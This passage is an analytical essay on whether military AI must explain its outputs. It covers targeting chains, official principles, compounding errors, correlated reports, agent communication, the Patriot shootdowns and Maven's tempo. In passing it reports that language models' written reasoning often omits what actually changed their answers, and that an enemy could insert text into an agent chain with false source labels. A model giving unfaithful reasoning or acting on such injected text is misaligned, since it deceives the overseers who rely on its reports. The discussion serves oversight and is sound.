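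The program that ranks houses gives a short, clear and faithful explanation, but the attack would still be unlawful because nobody may attack civilians for being related to a soldier. The explanation does help a legal adviser, who can see from it at once that the attack must be forbidden. If the program were opaque, its output would look like any other list of targets, and the adviser might approve it.

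Nobody knows which patterns make the sonar network mark a rock as a mine, but a false mark takes the sailors only a few minutes to check with the camera. Missing a real mine is more serious, so the navy needs to know how often this happens, and it can find out by laying dummy mines. The same network would belong in the right-hand column if the navy began firing torpedoes at everything the network marked. Because the same software can be used in either way, no supplier can sell a system that is ethical in every use.

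Part of the wrong done to travellers at the checkpoint is that the soldiers can't tell them why the program flagged them, so the travellers have nothing to dispute. If the soldiers could say that the flag came from a phone number, a traveller could reply that the phone was second-hand. The soldiers may owe the traveller an explanation even if they have no use for it themselves.

### Whether ethical use requires an explanation

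The checkpoint example suggests that ethics sometimes requires an explanation. According to a well-known argument, it always does when people use force on a machine's advice. The argument is that someone must be responsible for every use of force, that people can be responsible only for what they understand, and that they can understand a machine's decision only if they have an explanation of it.

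Hardly anyone disputes that someone must be responsible, but whether that person must understand the system depends on what "responsible" means. Superiors can hold a commander responsible for using a system without understanding it, and doing so may be exactly what the commander did wrong. If ignorance removed responsibility, commanders would have an incentive to learn as little as possible about their systems. However, acting responsibly does require enough understanding to foresee what is likely to happen. An artillery officer can manage without knowing the chemistry of the propellant, but has to know how widely the shells scatter.

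The claim that understanding needs an explanation is the weakest part of the argument, because people can learn a lot from tests. Suppose trials show that the truck program flags 95% of missile launchers and 1% of other trucks, and that a region has 10,000 trucks, of which 20 are launchers. The program will flag 19 launchers and about 100 other trucks, so only 19 of about 119 flags, or 16%, will be right. An officer who has done this arithmetic understands, without an explanation of any flag, that it would be indefensible to attack based on a flag alone.

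The arithmetic doesn't show which 19 trucks are the launchers. A patrol or a second sensor could find out, and then nobody would need to know why the program flagged them. An explanation could also help by showing, for example, that the program reacted to snow beside the truck. Explanations matter most when the program's output is the main evidence, nobody can check it another way in time, and a mistake would kill or imprison someone. But even a faithful explanation doesn't establish that the truck is a launcher, so often nobody should act on the output at all.

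An explanation also doesn't determine who is responsible. Gaetjens and colleagues found that Australia's defence department needed an accountability framework for decisions that people make with AI or leave to it. Without one, an operator could fully understand a recommendation, yet the operator, commander and developer could each believe that one of the others was accountable for following it.

### What the Pentagon and NATO promise

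Official principles treat explainability as one part of ethical AI. The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, after 15 months of consultation. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives their text. NATO adopted six in 2021, most of which closely match the Pentagon's.

| Pentagon, 2020 | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability |
| Equitable | Bias mitigation |
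| Traceable | Explainability and traceability |
| Reliable | Reliability |
| Governable | Governability |
| (none) | Lawfulness |

The Pentagon's list of ethical principles for AI has no principle of lawfulness because the department meant it to build on existing law, including the law of war. The department considers AI "traceable" if relevant personnel have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, its development and its operation, and if its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit. This requires people to understand the system as well as keep records, but only the system as a whole, so a force could comply fully and still be unable to say why a program flagged a particular truck.

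NATO's principle has explainability in its title, but under its text applications need only be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review and validation. It doesn't mention operators or individual outputs. The two principles therefore differ less than their names suggest, and Kenney's demand went beyond both. A force might satisfy either with extensive documentation, the kind of formality Wood warns about.

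Both texts rely on the word "appropriate". Tan reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment. Some vagueness is reasonable here too, since a mine hunter and a strike planner need different explanations. But neither principle specifies who must decide what is appropriate for each system.

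The Pentagon's principles still exist on paper. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed them in 2021 and added tenets for putting them into practice, according to the Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditor, still describes "Responsible AI" as the department's way of implementing the principles.

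Hegseth gave "responsible AI" a different emphasis in a January 2026 strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. Under that heading, he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose usage policies could limit lawful military applications. He also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. Defense One (2026) noted that the memo never mentions the ethical use of AI. Yet the memo does call for "interpretable results" from one deterrence project. Armed forces can evidently want to understand a system's results for purely military reasons.

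Hegseth also wants the latest AI models in service within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for personnel to gain an appropriate understanding of each one.

The principles have also been slow to affect practice. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI, and in February the division in charge had filled only three of its ten posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed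 the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The survey can't show how common these problems are, because some of the projects were at an early stage and ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February.

NATO's principles are more firmly established, although they aren't law either. NATO's *Innovation and technology*, a web page updated on November 30, 2026, still lists all six, and the alliance has a review board for the responsible use of AI. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO added that allied test centres need to be able to determine whether an application can be used in line with the principles. But to test whether an application is "appropriately understandable", the centres would first have to decide who should understand it and what decision that person has to make.

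### Whether people can explain themselves any better

Demanding explanations from machines may seem unfair if people can't explain their own decisions. Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, draws on psychology to argue that they often can't. In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words, and those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide as a laundry detergent. When asked why, they said they liked the box or their mother used it, and nobody mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women from photographs. The experimenter sometimes gave them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed the switch only 25% of the time. Otherwise, they explained a choice they hadn't made, for example by saying they liked earrings.

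Kovite, a military lawyer, gives an example of human bias in war. In 2011, American soldiers in Afghanistan called in an air attack on girls who were cutting grass with sickles. They had mistaken the girls for men building a fighting position, at least one of them with a weapon. The soldiers had been attacked in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks this probably made them see danger where there was none. She concludes that explainable machines could be easier to correct than people, whose biases are hidden even from themselves.

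Kovite therefore supports explainable AI, but her evidence can also be used against requiring it. If armed forces accept unreliable explanations from soldiers, it is unclear why they should demand faithful ones from software.

One reply is that people's poor self-knowledge undermines their explanations more than their justifications. Kovite discusses Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. He said that the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles, that the warning system was new, that the message had passed its checks suspiciously quickly, and that ground radar had not confirmed it. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, which Kovite thinks probably drove the decision. Even if she is right, the other four reasons were good ones, and his superiors could check them.

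The experiments are also weaker evidence about military decisions than they seem. Kovite acknowledges that people can often identify what influenced them if it was noticeable and they find its influence plausible. An officer who orders an attack because of an intercepted message is more likely to know that the message influenced the decision than a student is to know that "ocean-moon" influenced an answer. Armed forces also have long experience of questioning, training and disciplining people, and much less experience of correcting a neural network that reacts to patterns nobody can see.

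Kovite hoped that machines would explain themselves better, but the results have been mixed. In Young's tests, language models often failed to mention the hint that had changed their answer, much as the students failed to mention the words. But Young could rerun the same question without the hint and see the answer change. Nobody can rerun Petrov's decision without his gut feeling to see whether it would change. A machine's explanation is therefore easier to test than a person's, even when it is no more accurate.

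Kovite's other example from Afghanistan is harder to blame on poor self-knowledge. In 2015, American forces attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz and killed about 40 civilians, having mistaken the hospital for a similarly shaped building that the Taliban occupied. One of the aircrew had asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person directing them from the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the nine people there were hostile. Kovite thinks a machine would be unlikely to use such circular reasoning. But the reply was a clear explanation, and quite possibly a faithful one. It was wrong because it assumed the crew was looking at the right compound. A program with the wrong building marked as its target could make the same mistake.

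### Whether explanations help the enemy

Another objection is that a system its own side can inspect is also easier for an enemy to predict. A launcher crew that learned which radio signal the truck program relies on would switch off its radio.

An enemy that knows which cues a program uses to recommend targets could cause wrongful attacks. For example, if the program treats a certain type of radio as a cue, the enemy could hide such radios in a convoy of refugees so that the program would recommend firing on the convoy. Keeping these cues secret may therefore protect civilians as well as the force that uses the program.

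Keeping a system opaque to its own operators is a poor way to keep it secret. An enemy can send out decoy trucks with and without radios and watch which ones are attacked. Even if the system uses 20 such cues, the enemy could learn a lot from about 20 decoys, each missing a different cue. If the system's owner doesn't know which cues matter, the enemy may discover a weakness first.

Cryptographers design for this problem by assuming that an opponent knows everything about a cipher except the key. The comparison is limited because a force can change a key quickly, but a trick that fools a recognition program may keep working until engineers retrain the program. Armed forces therefore have good reason to hide some of what they know about their systems.

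A force can keep an enemy from learning a system's weaknesses without withholding every explanation. It could keep the explanation software at headquarters instead of on a drone that the enemy might capture. It could also show operators only the cues behind the current recommendation, and restrict the full list of weaknesses to engineers and commanders. But an operator in the field might then not learn about a weakness that matters that day. Wood's trained teams have an advantage here, because an enemy can't copy a crew's experience as easily as a file.

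Secrecy is a bigger problem for people outside the armed forces. An operator or investigator with a security clearance can read a classified explanation, but the family of someone killed by mistake can't, even though they may have the strongest moral claim to one.

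## Decisions passed from one machine to another

In a machine-to-machine decision, one system acts on another's output with no human judgment between them. Such a decision is harder to explain than the output of a single program because its cause may be several programs earlier, in software the operator has never seen.

*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) comes from Scale AI, a company that wants to supply the Pentagon with AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions. In one of the company's designs, a low-quality sensor that picks up something unusual immediately directs a better sensor to investigate. This harms nobody directly, but a camera that turns toward one road may stop watching another without any person having chosen between them.

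If a person approves only the final recommendation in a chain of machine decisions, no one checks the earlier decisions. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human who is involved only at the end may provide just the appearance of control.

### What each program passes on and drops

Suppose a drone photographs a truck half hidden under camouflage netting. A sensor model labels the truck in the image, a fusion program merges the label with other reports, a ranking program sets the truck's priority, and a planning program assigns a weapon.

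| Program | What it passes on | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor model | "Missile launcher", a score of 0.80, the position and the time | The image, the netting, and the second most likely label, "mobile crane" |
| Fusion | One map symbol, "launcher, confirmed" | The score, the age of each report, and how many separate sources there were |
| Ranking | Third place on a list of 40 targets | How narrowly the truck beat the fourth target |
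| Planner | A rocket battery, a firing time and "95%" | Everything about the truck except its position |

The planner's 95% is the chance that the rocket will hit that position, but an operator could easily mistake it for the chance that the truck is a launcher.

It is reasonable for each program to drop information, since the planner wouldn't choose a better battery if it received the whole image. But if a message contains only "missile launcher", no later program can tell that the object might have been a crane. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loss in teams of language-model agents, which have to compress their findings into messages.

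### Why four explanations do not make one

Suppose each program gives a faithful explanation. The sensor model's score came mostly from the long chassis and a row of tubes, and a shadow added 0.06. The fusion program marked the truck as a confirmed launcher because it accepts any image label that scores at least 0.75. The ranking program put the truck third because launchers within range of a friendly airfield go near the top. The planner chose the closest battery that could reach it.

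Without the shadow, the score would have been 0.74, the fusion program would have rejected the label, and the truck would never have reached the list. The recommendation therefore depended on the shadow. Of the four explanations, only the sensor model's includes the shadow, and it lists it as a minor factor and leaves out the fusion program's threshold.

To discover this, someone would have to remove the shadow from the image and rerun all four programs, which requires a working copy of each in the version the unit used that day. The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy orders program managers to buy AI in modular parts with documented connections, which would make it easier to rerun a chain. But the modules are meant to let the department replace parts as fast as companies release new ones, which could make it harder. If a new sensor model gives the same truck 0.72, the recommendation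 disappears, even though the other three programs haven't changed.

A complete record doesn't always reveal which step mattered. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Liao, Zhai and colleagues, most of them from China's National University of Defense Technology, studied 184 logs of tasks that teams of language-model agents had failed. They looked for the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. Their method identified the right agent in 74% of one set of logs and 67% of the other, but the exact step in only 33% and 50%. No other method they compared found the step more often. Their method used a language model to judge whether a correction would have helped. Rerunning the tasks would test this more directly but take far more computing.

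### How errors build up

If each of the four programs is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If ten programs each pass their results to the next, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. The last program may still display 95%, because that figure covers only its own step.

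The errors of real programs are rarely independent, but in a short chain this makes only a limited difference. The chance that all four programs are right is lowest, at 80%, when each fails on a different 5% of cases, and highest, at 95%, when all four fail on the same 5%. The displayed figure is therefore the most optimistic one possible.

A chain can also recover from an error if a later step catches it. Kim and colleagues measured how much such checks help by running 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. When agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, the team amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. A coordinating agent that checked the results reduced the factor to 4.4. The tasks were civilian, such as financial analysis and web research, so these factors don't apply directly to a targeting chain. In a planning game where each step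 depended on the ones before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent, which is a reason to keep chains short.

An agent that checks another agent's decisions helps only if it sometimes disagrees. According to *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, groups of large models reach almost total consensus and correct hardly any errors, while small models remain more independent. The paper attributes this partly to capable models writing more persuasive reasons, which make other models more likely to defer. If a force upgraded every agent in a chain, each agent's judgment might therefore improve while the agents became less likely to correct one another's errors.

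### Two reports, or one report twice

Agreement between programs is good evidence only if the programs have separate sources. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 buildings in a district, or 10%, are military. A program correctly labels 90% of the military buildings as military, but also mislabels 10% of the civilian ones as military. That makes 90 buildings of each kind, so a building that one program labels as military has a 50% chance of being military.

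A second program with the same error rates examines those 180 buildings independently. It reports 81 of the 90 military buildings and 9 of the 90 civilian ones. A building that both programs report therefore has a 90% chance of being military. If the second program only copies the first, it reports all 180 buildings and the chance stays at 50%.

The general rule is

odds after the reports = odds before × (0.90 / 0.10)ⁿ

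where the odds before are 1 to 9 and n is the number of independent reports. A fusion program that counts three copies as three independent reports would calculate odds of 81 to 1, or almost 99%, for a building that is as likely to be a clinic or a school as a barracks.

The operator's screen might show both the 90% case and the 50% case as "2 reports: military". A better display for the copied report would be "Both reports come from one drone image, taken at 06:10. Chance that the building is military: 50%." An operator who reads that can ask for another source, which is more useful here than learning which pixels affected the first program.

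Software can't reliably tell from the reports alone whether they come from copying or from independent observation. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that both can produce identical sets of reports, even though the two cases can justify different conclusions. Bara also had a language model write reports on invented documents, and combined the reports as if they were independent. The range given for the unknown quantity contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same source, because the range had become far too narrow.

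Looking for similar wording doesn't reliably show how many sources a set of reports came from. When Bara changed how the reports were written, a tool for finding duplicates changed its count of separate groups by about 1.4 on average. A fourfold change in the real number of sources changed the count by only 0.04.

Many cases lie between copying and independence. Ten programs that examine one photograph may each notice something different, but they share its blur and its camera angle. If their errors follow a normal distribution, are equally large, and have the same correlation ρ with one another, then k reports are worth

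k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, two reports are worth about 1.3 and ten are worth about 1.8. No number of programs would make the photograph worth more than two independent reports. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents can be less independent than they look for other reasons too, such as sharing a model, a document collection or a tool.

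A report can also return to its sender. Suppose one headquarters' program passes an estimate to another's, which merges it and sends the result back. *State Estimation* (2026) works through this loop with a single original measurement. If both programs treat each message as new evidence, their calculated uncertainty shrinks toward zero, although nobody has observed anything since that measurement, an effect the text compares to the way a rumour comes to be accepted as true.

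Engineers who combine sensor data have long known about the risk of double-counting shared information. According to *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019), the exact remedy is to track the pedigree of every piece of information so that a program can remove whatever two estimates share. When the pedigree is unknown, cautious methods assume a lot of overlap and so discard some real evidence.

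Telling a language model to count each source only once can make its answers worse when the reports are independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four models sets of six reports, three from each of two sources, and told them how strongly the reports from the same source depended on each other. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came very close to the mathematically correct answer without the instruction. When given the instruction, they followed it in all 744 cases and did worse, because they left out four useful reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies.

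Written labels can't be trusted on their own either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models gave a message different weight depending on its stated source, even when nothing authenticated that source. An enemy who could insert text into the chain could label an invented report as satellite imagery. The record of sources therefore has to come from a part of the system that the agents and their messages can't alter.

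### Whether machines must explain themselves to each other

Kenney argues that algorithms must explain their decisions to each other, which goes further than asking them to explain their decisions to people. But machines can cooperate without explanations. For decades, military data links have carried aircraft positions and identities between computers in fixed formats that don't include reasons.

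A reason helps a receiving program only if the program can act on it. Suppose a sensor program reports that its label depended on a radio signal. If the fusion program then receives a report that the signal was false, it can withdraw the label. A planner could not use the fact that the truck has a long chassis in a similar way. Programs mostly need the source and age of each other's results, their uncertainty, and what would invalidate them. Kenney was right that a bare answer is often not enough, but most of this additional information is provenance rather than the kind of explanation a person would want. Persuasive reasons may even do harm if they make one model accept another's mistake.

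The form of the messages also determines what a person can learn from them afterwards.

| Form of message | What a person can read later | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Structured, with fixed fields | Each value exactly as the program sent it | Anything for which there is no field |
| Natural language | The whole message, without special tools | Doubts the text omits, and whether its reasons are the real ones |
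| A model's internal numbers | Nothing directly | What the message meant |

Structured messages are the easiest to check automatically. For example, a fusion program can reject every report with an empty source field. But if the format has no field for netting, the sensor model can't report that netting covered half the truck, whereas an agent that writes sentences could. In *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of how agents communicate, Liu points out that such text also serves as an audit log. But the text can omit what actually changed the answer, as Young and others found that models' written reasoning often does.

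In some newer systems, one agent passes another the numbers it computed while processing its material instead of text, so neither has to spend time writing or reading. Liu argues that this can also preserve more information. A word or part of a word conveys at most about 17 bits, while the model's internal state when it chooses that word consists of thousands of numbers. This compares how much each can hold, and much of the internal state may contain nothing useful.

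Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested what such messages contribute. A sending agent was given a list of four made-up names, each paired with a code word, and the receiving agent had to identify the name paired with a particular word. With the sender's internal numbers, one model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With numbers from an irrelevant list, it was right about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing among four names.

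The researchers then gave the receiver the numbers from a different question. About 64% of its answers matched the wrong list. A misdirected message could mislead a military planner, and nobody reading the log would see anything wrong. But the same kind of swap could help investigators show that a message affected the result, even if they can't tell what it meant.

On ordinary exam questions, which the receiver could answer alone, it scored about the same whether it received the right numbers or those from another question. In the main family of models, the researchers ruled out a benefit of 2.8 percentage points or more. An armed force that required readable messages might therefore lose some speed but little accuracy when its agents already have the same information.

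Liu suggests using natural language where people need to oversee the system, and internal numbers for intermediate messages that users don't need to see. This is reasonable for many office tasks but unsuitable for targeting. In the truck example, an intermediate message left out the possibility of a crane.

### What the Pentagon is building

Agent Network, one of seven leading projects in the January 2026 strategy, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The strategy also says that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that AI systems don't do quite what people intend.

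The Pentagon launched Agent Network in June 2026. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says that the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. Palantir, whose software underlies Maven, is working on the network with a newer company, Lumbra. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will include "predictive targeting" and that units will share one network instead of building separate tools.

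The announcement says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. But commanders can choose only among the options they see. If one agent discards a report and another never receives it, a possible target, or a reason not to attack one, may be lost before any person has considered it. A commander would need to know what the agents excluded as well as why they recommended the remaining options.

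A common network helps with provenance because the department could require every agent to record its sources in the same way. It could also spread errors widely. Maven has more than 50,000 users, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer in testimony to Congress (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). If a unit repeats a label from Maven in its own report, and that report is fed back into Maven, the label could appear to have been independently confirmed.

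Stanley also said that the department had deployed more than 60,000 agents through GenAI.mil, its general AI platform. Stanley's examples were searching the US legal code and giving guidance on the law of armed conflict, so the number is little evidence of how agents are used in warfare. Army Cyber Command's use of agents is closer to operations. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command is building a team of agents to defend and attack networks. People check the agents' work every day, and the command plans to let agents do more alone as they prove reliable.

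Official policy emphasizes control more than explanation. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of the autonomous weapons directive, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines all four terms but not explainability. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them. For a chain of agents, that seems to require at least some readable record of what the agents passed to one another.

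Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said that a final human approval may not ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing was held after a deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

### When opposing systems react to each other

A chain of machine decisions can also include the enemy's machines. Suppose two countries each use a program to decide how many drones to keep in the air near a disputed border, and each program keeps 50% more in the air than it detects on the other side. Country A has 10 drones up, so country B's program raises its number to 15. A's program responds with 23, B's with 35, and A's with 53. By the tenth response, A would need about 600.

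Both programs could explain every step faithfully. A's commander would read that the program had put up 23 drones because it detected 15, and B's that the program had put up 15 because it detected 10. Neither explanation shows why the numbers keep growing. That depends on both rules together. If A's program multiplies the number it detects by a, and B's by b, the numbers grow when

a × b > 1

Here the product is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If B's program had kept 60% as many drones as it detected, the product would be 0.9 and the numbers would gradually fall. A's program and its explanations would follow the same rule in both cases, so A could not explain the outcome without knowing b, which B keeps secret. Kenney's idea that machines should explain themselves to each other would not help, because B has good reason to make its program's explanations misleading.

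The Pentagon plans for such encounters in its strategy. One project, Swarm Forge, is meant to find new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities". Another, Ender's Foundry, is meant to improve simulations so that US forces stay ahead of opponents who use AI. Simulations could show A's commanders what happens for many possible values of b, but not which value B is using or whether B will change it during a crisis.

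A could also forbid its program to launch more than 20 drones without a person's approval. This would keep A's launches from growing past 20 automatically, whatever rule B uses, and A's commanders would not need an explanation of B's program. Wood, who values predictability above explanations, would probably favor this limit. But if B's 35 drones were the start of a real attack, A could send only 20 against them until someone approved more, and that person might have only seconds to find out whether the attack was real.

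## When decisions come faster than people can review them

Most adults read about four words a second. The explanation that suited the surveillance drone operator in the earlier example has nearly 90 words, so it takes more than 20 seconds to read, and getting a newer wind report takes longer. An operator preparing to launch a drone has that time, but an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile doesn't. Military decisions fall roughly into three time scales, and each allows time for a different kind of explanation.

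| Time available | Typical decision | Explanation a person can use |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds, up to about a minute | Whether to shoot at an approaching aircraft or missile | A symbol and perhaps one warning of a few words |
| Minutes | Whether to strike a missile launcher before it moves | The main reason, its source and age, and what would change the recommendation |
| Hours or days | Which depots and headquarters to attack in a campaign | A full explanation in layers, with the alternatives |

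An air-defence crew has to know almost everything about its system before the warning sounds. Fast targeting allows slightly more time for questions. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, describes how the Americans found a Russian mobile missile launcher and told the Ukrainians, who hit it 18 minutes later. Passing the message and aiming the weapon must have taken some of that time, so whoever approved the strike probably had a few minutes to ask what the evidence was. Campaign planners have time to ask why the software left a depot off the list, change an assumption and run it again, or give a lawyer an afternoon to review the explanation.

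A decision that starts slowly can also become urgent. Planners may study a bridge for a week, but if a bus stops on it four minutes before the missile arrives, the explanation they read earlier will not account for the bus.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Late on March 22, 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

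The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

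The system classified objects partly by how they flew and whether they answered the challenge. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, to cover the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's transponder, which answers challenges, had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider airspace picture. The battery's crew also lacked the codes for a second kind of challenge that all coalition aircraft used.

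The American and British inquiries emphasized different causes. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures and rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it listed the rules, the broad criteria and the training among the causes. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had little practice in identifying false alarms. The board also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

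An explanation on the screen probably would not have saved the Tornado. People had written the Patriot's criteria, so the system wasn't opaque as a neural network is. A faithful explanation might have read "Anti-radiation missile: flight path matches, no reply to challenge." The crew already knew about the missing reply, and the rest would probably have made them more confident that the target was a missile. The warning "A descending aircraft can also match" would have been far more useful, and they could have read it in two seconds. But a designer who had foreseen that confusion could have narrowed the criteria instead.

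After this shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before the system fired. Units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this arrangement and how it failed. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with such systems, worked on the Army's review of the shootdowns.

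Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing several batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor used its own seeker to look for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit a US Navy F-18.

The officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The missing explanation was "If you return a launcher to ready, it will fire." It describes how the whole system behaves, and the officer needed to know it thoroughly before the false track appeared. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the recommendation was unfair, since in both cases the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

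Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode since the early 1990s. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nobody expects a friendly aircraft. At lower altitudes, many more objects are hard to identify. General Michael Vane, who asked for the review, described the crew's job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley concludes that a system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the crew has the authority to overrule it.

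Hawley mostly recommends training crews on hard cases instead of rote drills, and keeping them in the job long enough to become good at it. This supports Wood's case for trained teams. But Hawley also says that operators must understand how the system works and how its control rules determine what it does, which is also a form of explanation, learned months before anyone needs it. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military buys and develops software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its cases. The two accounts are compatible, because training has to make up for whatever the designers overlooked.

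### How Maven speeds up targeting

The Maven Smart System mostly works on the two slower scales. Manson compares it to Google Earth for war, a map where users can click white dots to see an object's coordinates and elevation and whether it is friendly. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added many more. The sources include drone video, radar and intercepted signals.

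Computer-vision models detect objects in the video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can check the label, select the target and compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result in the same program. Staff previously did this in eight or nine separate systems and moved each detection between them by hand.

Large language models arrived later. They speed up the steps around a decision but don't find targets in images, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that the models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest courses of action. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to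 "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). CSIS also gives a fivefold increase, but it takes the figure from an official quoted in Manson's book, and GZERO Media was interviewing Manson, so the two reports are not independent. Neither explains what counts as processing a target.

Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later came to trust it. As possible targets appeared on the screen, the targeter ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why they had been flagged. Manson doesn't say whether this happened in the Iran war, or how many of the targets were correct. If nearly all were, clicking quickly might have been reasonable, but automation bias would look the same. The targeter couldn't tell which it was without knowing why the machine had flagged the targets or checking some of them another way.

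People had reason to check Maven's output. In US military tests as of 2024, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts, according to Tech Brew. The software has changed a good deal since then, so these figures don't describe the system that the United States took to war in February 2026.

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The first day was a peak, and after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). AI may not have been the reason for the peak, as Manson points out in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). A force with enough aircraft and missiles can hit a long list of targets quickly if it has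 had time to prepare the list.

### How long each review could take

A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. An article in War on the Rocks, a website about military strategy, describes this as roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That would be right only if a single person reviewed every target, one after another, on the day of the strike. In practice reviewers work in parallel and may have examined many of the targets earlier. The time for each review depends on how many people share the work:

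minutes per review = (reviewers × minutes in a shift) / targets

Twenty people who each work one eight-hour shift have 20 × 480 = 9,600 minutes between them.

| Targets a day | Time for each with 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 24 minutes | about 8 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 minutes | about 21 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 minutes | about 104 |

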